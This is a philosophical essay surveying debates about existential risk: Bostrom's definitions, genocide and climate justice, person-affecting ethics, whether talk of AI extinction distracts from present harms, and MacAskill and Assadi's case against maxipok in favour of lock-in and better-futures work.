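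The loss caused by a genocide is certainly permanent. If everyone who speaks a language and practises its religion is dead, later generations may read about that way of life, but they can't resume it. Bostrom's definition excludes most genocides through the word "drastically", because humanity as a whole can still achieve most of what it could before. The maturity standard excludes them even more firmly, because a genocide would count only if it somehow stopped the rest of the world from reaching technological maturity.

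Suppose the world has a hundred peoples, and one of them destroys another every ten years. After 990 years only the conquering people remain, and they go on to reach technological maturity. Under the maturity standard, no existential catastrophe has happened. Bostrom's full definition could count the result as a flawed realization, but only if the surviving civilization was dismal and nobody could improve it. If it was prosperous and happy, the full definition would not count the 99 genocides as an existential catastrophe either.

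*Endgame Philosophy* also criticizes a graph of world population in Bostrom's 2013 paper. His caption notes that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. The graph shows that these events didn't stop population growth, but it can't show what was lost, because a population can return to its former size without bringing back any of the people or communities that died.

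In the same paper, Bostrom complained that a research database held more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy* repeated the search in March 2020 and found about 2,100 papers on dung beetles, only 100 on human extinction, and more than 7,000 on genocide. The chapter concludes that researchers on existential risk have ignored a large body of work on mass violence and how to prevent it. Much of that work could help them even by their own standard, for instance by explaining how a government comes to kill part of its population.

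Calling every genocide an existential catastrophe for humanity would still be a mistake, because it would remove the useful distinction between losing some of humanity's possible futures and losing nearly all of them. It is better to say whose existence is at stake. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, the political philosopher Alex McLaughlin (2024) notes that the threat can be to a person, a community, a state or humankind. He uses "existential risk" only for human extinction, but he says that the grievance about this focus is understandable and is part of the reason he has reservations about the term.

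The objection is partly about history. Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through many of the things other people fear most from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Bostrom's account dates human-made existential risk from the atomic bomb, which places these catastrophes in an age that was safer for the species but plainly not for the peoples who suffered them.

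### Who caused the harm, and what they owe

A volcanic eruption and another country's carbon emissions could each cause a famine that killed ten million people. If the survivors recovered equally well, the maturity standard would treat the two famines as identical. But nobody is to blame for the eruption, whereas the polluting country may have a duty to the victims to compensate them and change its behaviour.

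McLaughlin asks why climate activists often warn of human extinction while philosophers who write about climate justice rarely do. His explanation is that theories of climate justice forbid warming long before it threatens extinction. Another possible explanation is that the activists are wrong about the risk. McLaughlin doesn't claim that extinction is likely, but he thinks longtermists have been too quick to rule it out, partly because they pay too little attention to indirect effects.

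These theories cover the damage from warming, the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of adapting. Before anyone can divide the two costs fairly, they have to decide how much damage is acceptable. The philosopher Simon Caney calls this limit the "Just Target". On one version, climate change must not prevent anyone, now or later, from getting basic goods such as food, education and healthcare. On Darrel Moellendorf's version, which philosophers usually regard as less demanding, it must not set back the fight against global poverty. He thinks even this standard rules out warming of more than 1.5°C.

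All versions of the target also rule out extinction, so philosophers had no reason to discuss it separately while they assumed that countries would do their duty. Because countries have not done so, McLaughlin turns to nonideal theory, the study of what people should do when others fail to meet their obligations.

Longtermists and philosophers of climate justice judge the same record on climate change very differently. MacAskill writes that "we are making great progress on climate change", whereas Henry Shue calls political action "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". Both descriptions have some basis. Policies have greatly reduced the warming that scientists expect, and that reduction matters most for the survival of civilization. But the remaining warming will still hurt many people who did little to cause it, even though the worst scenarios have become less likely. Ord also wants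 to keep the protection of humanity's future out of political disputes and avoid apportioning blame, while many philosophers of climate justice consider blame and redistribution central.

Using future value to set priorities can favour people who are already well off. Torres quotes a 2013 thesis by Nick Beckstead, who suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries produce more innovation, which benefits later generations. *Response* answers that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries, and that Beckstead himself gave money to fight poverty while he was a student. This answer clears him of indifference to the poor, but it makes their priority depend on how cheaply their lives can be saved, when many of us think they have a claim to help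 regardless.

Longtermists can reply that a ranking of risks isn't meant to cover all our duties. Someone who owes a neighbour $1,000 must repay it even if a charity would do more good with the money. Similarly, a country that has damaged its neighbours can owe them compensation even if AI safety research would save more lives per dollar. Bostrom allows for such duties, since he doesn't treat maxipok as an absolute rule.

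This reply defends the standard by narrowing its role. The standard can help a donor decide how to give money away, but it can't determine how a government should divide its whole budget, because the government may already owe part of that money to particular people. A strong longtermist who thinks the far future outweighs these debts has to defend that view separately, because it doesn't follow from the definition of existential risk.

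McLaughlin also considers whether the threat of extinction strengthens the case against climate injustice. The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity has a value of its own, apart from the wellbeing of its members, so each generation has some reason to keep it going. McLaughlin is unconvinced because people would suffer terribly in any realistic path to extinction, and our duty to prevent that suffering seems much weightier than Frick's reason. He also fears that describing humanity's value in terms such as rational thought and scientific knowledge could reflect one culture's ideals.

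He sees more promise in connecting existential risk with the ethics of protest. Andreas Malm, who defends sabotage of fossil fuel infrastructure, argues that property rights have to be balanced against a weight that tends "towards the infinite". His practical proposals are milder than this sounds, such as allowing activists to let down the tyres of large, polluting cars if they warn the owners. McLaughlin thinks the scale of the danger is plausibly relevant to which protests are permissible, but he notes the worry that appeals to extinction could be used to justify anything. Singer's warning about longtermists therefore applies to climate activists too, because a nearly infinite stake can outweigh every other consideration, whatever the risk.

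### People who may never exist

The large numbers in longtermist arguments mostly count people who don't exist and may never exist. On a person-affecting view of ethics, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so if humanity dies out, the people who would otherwise have been born don't suffer a loss, because they never exist.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, dispute MacAskill's comparison of longtermists with abolitionists and feminists. They argue that those movements responded to injustices of their own time, and that their successes helped the next generation of women and Black people. By contrast, people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity "are not wronged by never having existed".

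This view fits how most people think about having children. They think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony, but don't think a couple who could have a happy child must have one. The view also explains why many people see nothing catastrophic in the happy plateau. The emulated minds that might have lived in a more advanced civilization never exist, so they miss nothing. The people on the plateau might have lived longer with better medicine, but that loss is much smaller than losing nearly all the value of the future.

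The ranking changes completely only if possible people count for nothing, or almost nothing. Risk A from earlier is a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, and risk B is a 50 per cent chance of a billion deaths followed by full recovery. If only people now alive count, B is much worse. But if there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, A is worse as long as each possible life has more than about 1/20,000 of the weight of a present one. If extinction risk stays at 0.1 per cent a century, the expected future is shorter and the threshold rises to about 1/16. Someone who thinks possible people matter a little, or is unsure whether they matter, may therefore still reach the longtermist ranking.

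A strict person-affecting view also weakens the case for preventing climate change. Whether we close coal plants or build more will affect where people work and travel, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, almost nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If people in the hotter world have lives worth living, they can't say our pollution made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Critics who want to protect future generations from climate change but give no weight to possible people therefore need another principle, such as a duty not to leave anyone below a decent standard of living.

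Extinction is still a serious matter if we count only present people. Besides killing them, the prospect of it might take away some of their reasons for living. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so humanity will end when the last person now alive dies of old age. Nobody dies early, yet he thinks people would find it hard to care about many of their ordinary activities, including ones with no obvious connection to the future. McLaughlin notes a difficulty in testing this idea. Many young people already believe that climate change has doomed humanity, and although they report anger and fear, they have not generally become apathetic in the way Scheffler describes.

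For AI, the result depends heavily on the probability. If there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone within the lifetime of most people now alive, the expected number of deaths among them is up to 800 million, which is more than for B. If the chance is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, it is about 30 million. People who care only about the living can therefore agree with longtermists about AI if they think the risk is high and near, but they have much less reason to worry if they think it is small or distant.

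### Does AI risk distract from present harms?

Critics of the attention given to AI risk also argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Jecker and colleagues likewise say that the subject gets disproportionate weight because it grabs headlines, and that this draws attention away from questions such as who benefits from AI and who bears the burden of adapting to it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, including cyberattacks and disinformation.

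*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, sets out the argument in premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
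- It leads politicians to write laws about possible future systems instead of present ones.

If it has these effects, the argument continues, it distracts from the real harm AI is causing now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the new interest in extinction risk. More investment also wouldn't have to take money from present problems, because it could fund work on both. Many of the executives signed a 2023 statement about extinction risk from AI, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society who don't share their financial interests.

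These replies show that the critics haven't proved their case, but they don't rule out distraction. Jecker and colleagues reasonably worry about conflicts of interest. A company that warns about future superintelligence can look responsible while avoiding questions about the products it sells today. Even if its warnings are sincere, they may lead regulators to consult the company more and the people its products have harmed less. But a conflict of interest is a reason to check a warning carefully, not evidence that it is false. Jecker and colleagues themselves want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, including existential risks unrelated to AI.

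We can test part of the argument by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for something that looks interesting. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

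Evidence reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that talk of extinction does not crowd out other worries. People who saw headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a large effect on individuals, but a small one could be harder to detect. Suppose half a group would normally say they worry about bias in AI. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group they compare. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 48 per cent, they need nearly 10,000 in each. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing about extinction for several years.

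A more important limitation is that the experiments measured what people worry about, not how institutions divide their time and money. A member of parliament can worry about both biased software and superintelligence, but a committee that has time for ten hearings and spends eight on superintelligence has only two left for everything else. No survey of the public can show whether this is happening. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction and leaves open whether existential risk affects funding, political agendas and the kinds of expertise that governments seek. To find out, researchers would have to compare budgets, research grants and new laws before and after interest in existential risk increased, and account for other changes at the time.

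The available spending figures come from *Response*, written soon after Torres's 2021 essays. It puts spending on longtermist causes at roughly $200 million a year and philanthropic spending on climate change at $5 billion to $9 billion, with hundreds of billions more from governments and businesses. Even if all the longtermist money had come from climate charities, it would have been 2 to 4 per cent of their total. *Response* also says that longtermists are asking where the next dollar should go, and that almost all of them would like society to spend much more on the climate.

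These figures make it unlikely that longtermists had much effect on climate budgets at the time. They are little help in judging the effect on AI ethics, where the total budget may be small enough for a change of fashion to matter. A priority ranking is also meant to redirect some money. Jecker and colleagues note that MacAskill accepts that longtermism would move resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, makes this a central complaint about longtermism's effect on effective altruism, a movement that had paid more attention to the people and animals suffering now. Longtermists can argue that the money does more good after the change, but they have to accept that some lose by it.

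### When the same work serves both

Some work helps present people and also reduces existential risk, and Singer recommends looking for it. He says that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future if we live at a decisive moment in history, and will still have been worth doing if we don't. A possible explanation from the Prindle Institute (2022) is that people in fairer societies may be better able and more willing to deal with later crises.

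A reader of Singer's essay replied that it would be very surprising if fighting poverty reduced existential risk as much as research aimed directly at making AI safe. One project could be the best for both purposes, but we shouldn't expect that, just as we wouldn't expect the best malaria treatment to be the best cancer treatment. The overlap is clearer for pandemics. Faster vaccine development and early detection of new diseases would save lives in ordinary outbreaks and might also stop an engineered one.

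*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, so reducing that harm could protect both present and future people. This gives longtermists a reason to work on present harms, but perhaps not one that will satisfy their critics. If a biased program unfairly denies someone a job, the main reason to fix it is that it wrongs that person, not that fixing it would very slightly reduce the chance of extinction.

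In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no special weight to the distant future. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind officials already use for road safety and pollution, is enough to justify this spending.

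That analysis starts from how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Now suppose a programme lowers by one in 1,000 the chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone over the next decade. In a country of 340 million people, it saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.4 trillion, so the government should be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the programme if nothing cheaper would do the same job.

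The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the reduction in risk. If the programme lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, it is worth $34 billion. Nobody can measure such reductions directly, especially for AI, so a government could still waste a lot of money on work that achieved nothing. But the calculation leaves out all future people and everyone in other countries. Counting foreigners equally would multiply the benefit by more than twenty. The calculation does include survivable disasters, because a pandemic that kills ten million people is a large loss whether or not civilization recovers.

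A government that follows cost-benefit analysis would stop spending on risk reduction much sooner than a strong longtermist would. Suppose that after the cheaper measures are in place, another $100 billion would lower the risk by just one in a million. That would save 340 of the country's people in expectation, worth $3.4 billion, so the government should not spend the money. But if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the same reduction would save ten billion lives in expectation, at a cost of $10 each. A strong longtermist would pay for it, and would keep paying for smaller and smaller reductions until the present generation was much poorer. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't adopt a policy that requires so much sacrifice from its citizens. They also argue that the policy based on cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the reduction in existential risk that longtermists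 want.

The two approaches differ most over measures that do little for people now alive. An underground refuge for a few thousand people might allow humanity to rebuild after a disaster that killed everyone else. It is nearly worthless to the average citizen, who would have almost no chance of a place, but it could be one of the best purchases a longtermist could make. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for some projects of this kind, up to the amount citizens are willing to give for the sake of future generations. The usual calculation gives even less weight to permanent stagnation. A government that counted only the deaths of its present citizens would have no reason to spend anything to prevent a happy plateau, because it would kill nobody.

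## The objection that it neglects lasting but partial losses

A longtermist can give future people full weight, go by expected value and still reject the maturity standard. Suppose humanity reaches technological maturity under a constitution that nobody can ever change, and an injustice in it makes every later century 5 per cent worse than it would have been. This is not an existential catastrophe by the maturity standard, because humanity has reached maturity. Nor is it one under Bostrom's full definition, because 5 per cent is not a drastic loss. But if 10¹⁶ equally good lives lie ahead, the injustice does as much harm as preventing 5 × 10¹⁴ of them.

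In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) raise this objection against maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They agree that reducing existential risk is important but think some other ways of changing the distant future could matter just as much.

### Saving the future and improving it

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth nothing, the action's gain over the baseline is:

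(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

They call (P_x − P_b)K_b the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call P_x(K_x − K_b) its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments can remove the danger by forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But the world government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently give the authorities more control over citizens, which would make every later time 5 per cent less valuable.

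If the future is worth 1 without the world government, the existential impact of forming one is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so forming the world government makes the future worse in expectation. Under maxipok, we should still form it, because it increases the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who wanted only to reach technological maturity would support it too.

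If the weapons carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the result would change, because the world government would gain 0.10 and lose 0.05. Preventing extinction is therefore often worth a permanent sacrifice, but maxipok allows any sacrifice short of an existential catastrophe.

### Nearly worthless or nearly ideal

Maxipok would be a much safer rule if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and it also requires that nothing we do can move the future to a value between those extremes. Under Dichotomy, a world government that avoided existential catastrophe would lead to almost the same value as any other surviving society, so K_x and K_b would be almost equal and the trajectory impact would be close to zero.

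Bostrom has said his concept works best when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In a 2013 reply to Nick Beckstead, he conceded that if many equally plausible futures vary continuously in value, "the existential risk concept will be a less useful tool". He also pointed out that becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe.

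Maxipok would be a good guide to small changes in risk only if the clusters were very narrow. Suppose all surviving futures are worth between 99 and 100 per cent of the best one. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would still be worth about as much as cutting existential risk by one percentage point. Many projects that longtermists support would reduce the risk by far less.

MacAskill and Assadi think Dichotomy looks implausible at first sight. If one person permanently ruled the world, for example, the future could have almost any value, depending on what the ruler wanted. But they take three arguments for it seriously.

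### Would good societies converge?

Any civilization good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, much as a planet captures any object that comes close enough. Bostrom suggested something like this when he wrote that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best course over time.

People could converge by discovering what is right and acting on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is right and not care. If moral knowledge always changed people's motives, a dictator who liked his present aims could make sure he never heard the arguments. Evolutionary pressure might push societies in one direction, but people who understood the pressure could agree to resist it.

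A more economic argument starts from the fact that people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + y ÷ 1,000,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They will spend the first million units on themselves and the rest on doing good. If they have a trillion units, they will spend only a millionth of their wealth on themselves, even though they care very little about doing good.

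A very rich civilization, then, might spend nearly all its resources on moral projects. But some people's selfish wishes have no limit, such as living as long as possible or collecting as many galaxies as possible. Competition can also make selfish demand unlimited. A person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once nobody else is close, but if many people want this, none of them can safely stop. And people who do spend their wealth on moral projects may be mistaken about morality and could, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

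The economic argument explains why rich people might spend generously, but MacAskill and Assadi are right that it doesn't explain why they would choose the same things or choose well. Sharing evidence and arguments could bring together the views of people who want to do whatever is right, so they are more likely to converge than people who are each committed to a particular cause.

### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

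Futures would also cluster if value had an upper limit that was fairly easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of 100 billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. They have ended war, reversed the damage to nature and nearly eliminated suffering, including that of animals. Most of us would think this society had achieved at least much of what was possible, even if it never spread far beyond Earth.

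In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion held by the EA Forum for effective altruists, MacAskill gave a related example of a choice between a certain utopia and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times larger. If value rises in proportion to size, the gamble is worth twice as much as the certain utopia. MacAskill finds it hard to accept that we should therefore take the gamble, and we can avoid that conclusion if value has an upper limit.

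But the limit supports Dichotomy only if it falls within a narrow range. If it is too high, many surviving societies will fall well short of it. If it is so low that we have nearly reached it, the future no longer offers the huge gains that made existential risk so important.

A limit on total value also makes our decisions depend on people we can't affect. If distant aliens already live very good lives, the universe may be close to the limit, and adding a happy society here would add little value. Most people would think the number of happy aliens was irrelevant to what we should do on Earth. A very large alien population would also weaken the argument for Dichotomy, because anything we do would change the total by such a small fraction that twice as much happiness here would add almost exactly twice as much value, as if there were no limit.

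The most serious problem is suffering. A future in which vast numbers of beings live in agony seems to get worse as more of them are added, so there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible one less terrible could be extremely important.

Because of this imbalance, the view could even imply that extinction is better than survival. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If a good society in our solar system already achieves most of the value possible, a future that filled every star system with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who held the view and gave such a future more than a one-in-10²² chance would have to regard humanity's survival as bad in expectation, and so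 favor the extinction that we should prevent under maxipok.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Suppose some way of using matter and energy produces more than a thousand times as much value as nearly all the other likely ways. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is what matters, valorium might be a computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization that didn't make valorium would be nearly worthless by comparison, even if its people were happy.

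Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but this is irrelevant because the outcome depends on how people are likely to use their resources, and many of them will be trying to produce something good. Similarly, most possible arrangements of metal and rubber aren't working cars, but a car company will probably make cars.

People's reports of their own lives give some support to the idea of extreme value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, though that is still far below a factor of a thousand.

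Studies of perception suggest the opposite. Each time the strength of a light or sound is multiplied by a given factor, the sensation rises by about the same amount, and there is some evidence that pleasure works similarly. But this rule might hold only within one kind of experience. Holding two newborn babies may not be twice as good as holding one, for example, but holding one might still be vastly better than eating ice cream.

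MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two ways of spending ten years. In one, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life so far. In the other, you have three days of the best experience possible for any being, and the rest of the time is neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you prefer the ten good years, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as your own best.

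This preference is weak evidence, since people may be unable to imagine experiences far outside their own. Natural selection also favored making pain stronger than joy, because an animal can lose every chance of having offspring in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. A being designed for happiness might therefore be far happier than any human could be. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim but argue that, even if true, it would not be enough to establish Dichotomy.

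### Divided resources and uncertainty

Several groups with different values could share the future. Suppose ten groups divide the reachable stars equally. Three produce valorium, and the other seven produce almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 30 per cent of the best possible one, even though each group's share is either nearly ideal or nearly worthless.

In this example, raising the valorium producers' share from 30 to 31 per cent gains 1 per cent of the value of the best possible future. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains only 0.3 per cent, because the future it saves is worth 30 per cent of the best one. If we expect survivors to waste most of their opportunities, improving what they do becomes more valuable relative to ensuring they survive.

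A division among thousands of groups might support maxipok. If each chose its values independently, good and bad choices would tend to average out, and most surviving futures would have similar total value. We could then change the total only by affecting many groups at once, such as through the rules for dividing space or the beliefs settlers took with them.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that futures are always worth either zero or one, and a 50 per cent chance that their values are spread evenly between zero and one. We should then think there is a 40 per cent chance that the future will be worth between 0.1 and 0.9. Under Dichotomy, such futures are very unlikely, so we would need to be confident in it before relying on it.

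Someone could reply that the best futures would be far more valuable if Dichotomy were true, so Dichotomy should dominate our decisions even if it is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi answer that philosophers don't agree on how to compare the stakes under different theories of value. The reply also leads towards fanaticism. If we give extra weight to a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than most other things, we have to give still more to one on which it is 100,000 times better, unless we think that theory is at least a hundred times less likely. A theory on which it is ten billion times better could then outweigh both.

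### A permanent 1 per cent loss from climate change

Climate change could matter more if we counted permanent losses that are not drastic. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of making the whole future 1 per cent worse. The expected loss is 0.2 per cent of the future's value, which is as bad as a 0.2 per cent chance of losing everything.

These numbers are invented, but the result is twice Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change and 200 times Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk. Someone who counted only existential catastrophes would miss this loss. The result is still only a fiftieth of Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI, and AI could cause partial losses too. Including such losses gives us a reason to take climate change more seriously, but not necessarily to rank it above AI.

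The expected loss depends mostly on the damage being permanent. Suppose the climate damage instead lasts for 500,000 years, while people can live on Earth for 500 million. If value is spread evenly over that time, a 1 per cent loss during the damaged period is one part in 100,000 of the total. A 20 per cent chance of that loss is an expected loss of one part in 500,000, a thousand times smaller than if the damage were permanent. The proportion would be smaller still if most people eventually lived in space.

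Some damage would last for ever, as a species or language that dies out because of warming may never return. But people would probably find other things to value, and settlers around distant stars might never have encountered the species even if it had survived. The loss would reduce the value of the whole future by 1 per cent only if no later achievement could replace what was lost.

### Which effects would last?

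*Past and future trajectory changes* defines "trajectory changes" as improvements to the long-term future that don't come from preventing existential catastrophe, and requires them to be "sticky". Most political changes have not been sticky. If an unjust law has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each century, it will last 10,000 years on average, which is 1/50,000 of 500 million years.

The same doubt affects the world-government example. Suppose the government's harm has only a 20 per cent chance of being permanent and otherwise ends soon enough to be negligible. The expected loss is then 20 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent, which cancels the gain from preventing extinction. If the harm is less likely than that to be permanent, the world government is the better choice.

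Some people think the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view supports a different rule from maxipok, which is to maximize the chance that some civilization descended from ours survives. A civilization of machines that had killed us would count, so anyone who followed this rule would have little reason to work on aligning AI. The rule closely resembles the maturity standard when "humanity" is read in Bostrom's broad sense, and it has the same problem with AI successors.

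MacAskill and Assadi expect some choices to last because of lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check their current goals against the originals. Human rulers have no comparable way to ensure that their successors agree with them.

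Space settlement could also make the distribution of power permanent. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders might hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If this makes defence much easier than attack, whoever first settles a star system may control it for ever and keep the values they brought.

Something short-lived can still affect a later lock-in. A dictator who would normally hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, it could make the regime permanent.

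Climate change could have lasting effects in the same way. Suppose it raises by two percentage points the chance that authoritarian states will dominate the world at a crucial moment. If there is a 50 per cent chance of lock-in at that moment, and authoritarian dominance would reduce the future's value by 20 per cent, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of a permanent 1 per cent decline has the same expected loss. The warming need not last to cause this loss, but the political damage must come before the lock-in. If AGI arrives within a few decades, much of the damage from climate change will come too late to matter in this way.

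During Tremlett's symposium, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen put it to MacAskill that extinction clearly lasts, whereas the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions are much more likely to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

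Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, shares some of Mogensen's doubts. She notes that AI might allow dictators to live forever, but that new technology has often upset the balance of power. She also points out that the benefit of preventing extinction can be lost if humanity dies out a few decades later anyway.

Ben Millwood, a reader, replied to her that if space settlement protects our descendants from extinction, it might also protect their ideas and institutions. So a longtermist who relies on space settlement to end the dangerous period has some reason to expect other effects to last too.

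In the same discussion, MacAskill informally put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at under 1 per cent, and the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilization at over 50 per cent. He would lower the second figure if it covered only changes we could predict to be for better or worse, but it would still be higher than the first. In 2025 he had given 1 to 5 per cent for a slightly different question, whether an extinction event this century would leave Earth permanently without technologically capable life.

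Even if he is right, a likely event may be hard to influence. Suppose lock-in has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a campaign would make its result 0.1 per cent better. The campaign's expected gain is 0.05 per cent of the future's value, about as much as cutting the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. To choose between the two, we have to know which is easier, and we can't learn that from the high chance of lock-in.

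### Do most lock-ins already count?

Many of the worst lock-ins may count as existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, suggests that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

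Suppose nine out of ten harmful lock-ins destroy 95 per cent of the future's value, and the tenth destroys 20 per cent. Someone who counted only the drastic ones would miss about 2 per cent of the expected loss. If the proportions were reversed, they would miss about 65 per cent. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion therefore defends maxipok well if he is right about the proportions. But he offers it as an intuition, and we have no record of permanent lock-ins to check it against.

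His defence also depends on Bostrom's full definition. Once humanity has reached maturity, the maturity standard excludes losses of both 5 and 95 per cent, so someone who uses only that standard can't use this defence.

Cotton-Barratt also objects to calling maxipok false, because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and such a rule should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules that people could realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi test the more precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes, any action that is close to the best overall must be almost as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall gain might have to achieve 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

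One clear exception is enough to refute that claim, but people would also need a way to find better actions before they had reason to stop using maxipok. Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi offer useful suggestions but don't show that pursuing them would do more good on average than following maxipok. He has also argued that other rules may work better, and is not defending maxipok as a rule for everyone.

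MacAskill and Assadi's alternative is to work on "grand challenges", where the decisions people make could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Among other things, they suggest:

- making major treaties expire unless countries renew them;
- temporarily banning claims on resources in space;
- preventing any one company or country from controlling AGI.

A climate policy that removed half of the hypothetical 0.2 per cent loss would only just reach their threshold. But a government could measure that policy's effect on emissions far more easily than its effect on the next billion years. The threshold is useful for deciding what to investigate, but showing that a particular project meets it requires separate evidence.

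### Survival or better futures?

In March 2025 the EA Forum held a week-long debate on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. Tremlett, in *Announcing* (2025), defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth and placed every catastrophe that doesn't involve extinction on the "better futures" side. This division therefore differs from both the maturity standard and Bostrom's definition.

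| Outcome | Extinction, in the 2025 debate? | Existential catastrophe under the maturity standard? | Under Bostrom's full definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life from Earth dies out before maturity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mature civilization permanently loses 95% of its possible value | No | No | Yes |
| A mature civilization permanently loses 5% of its possible value | No | No | No |

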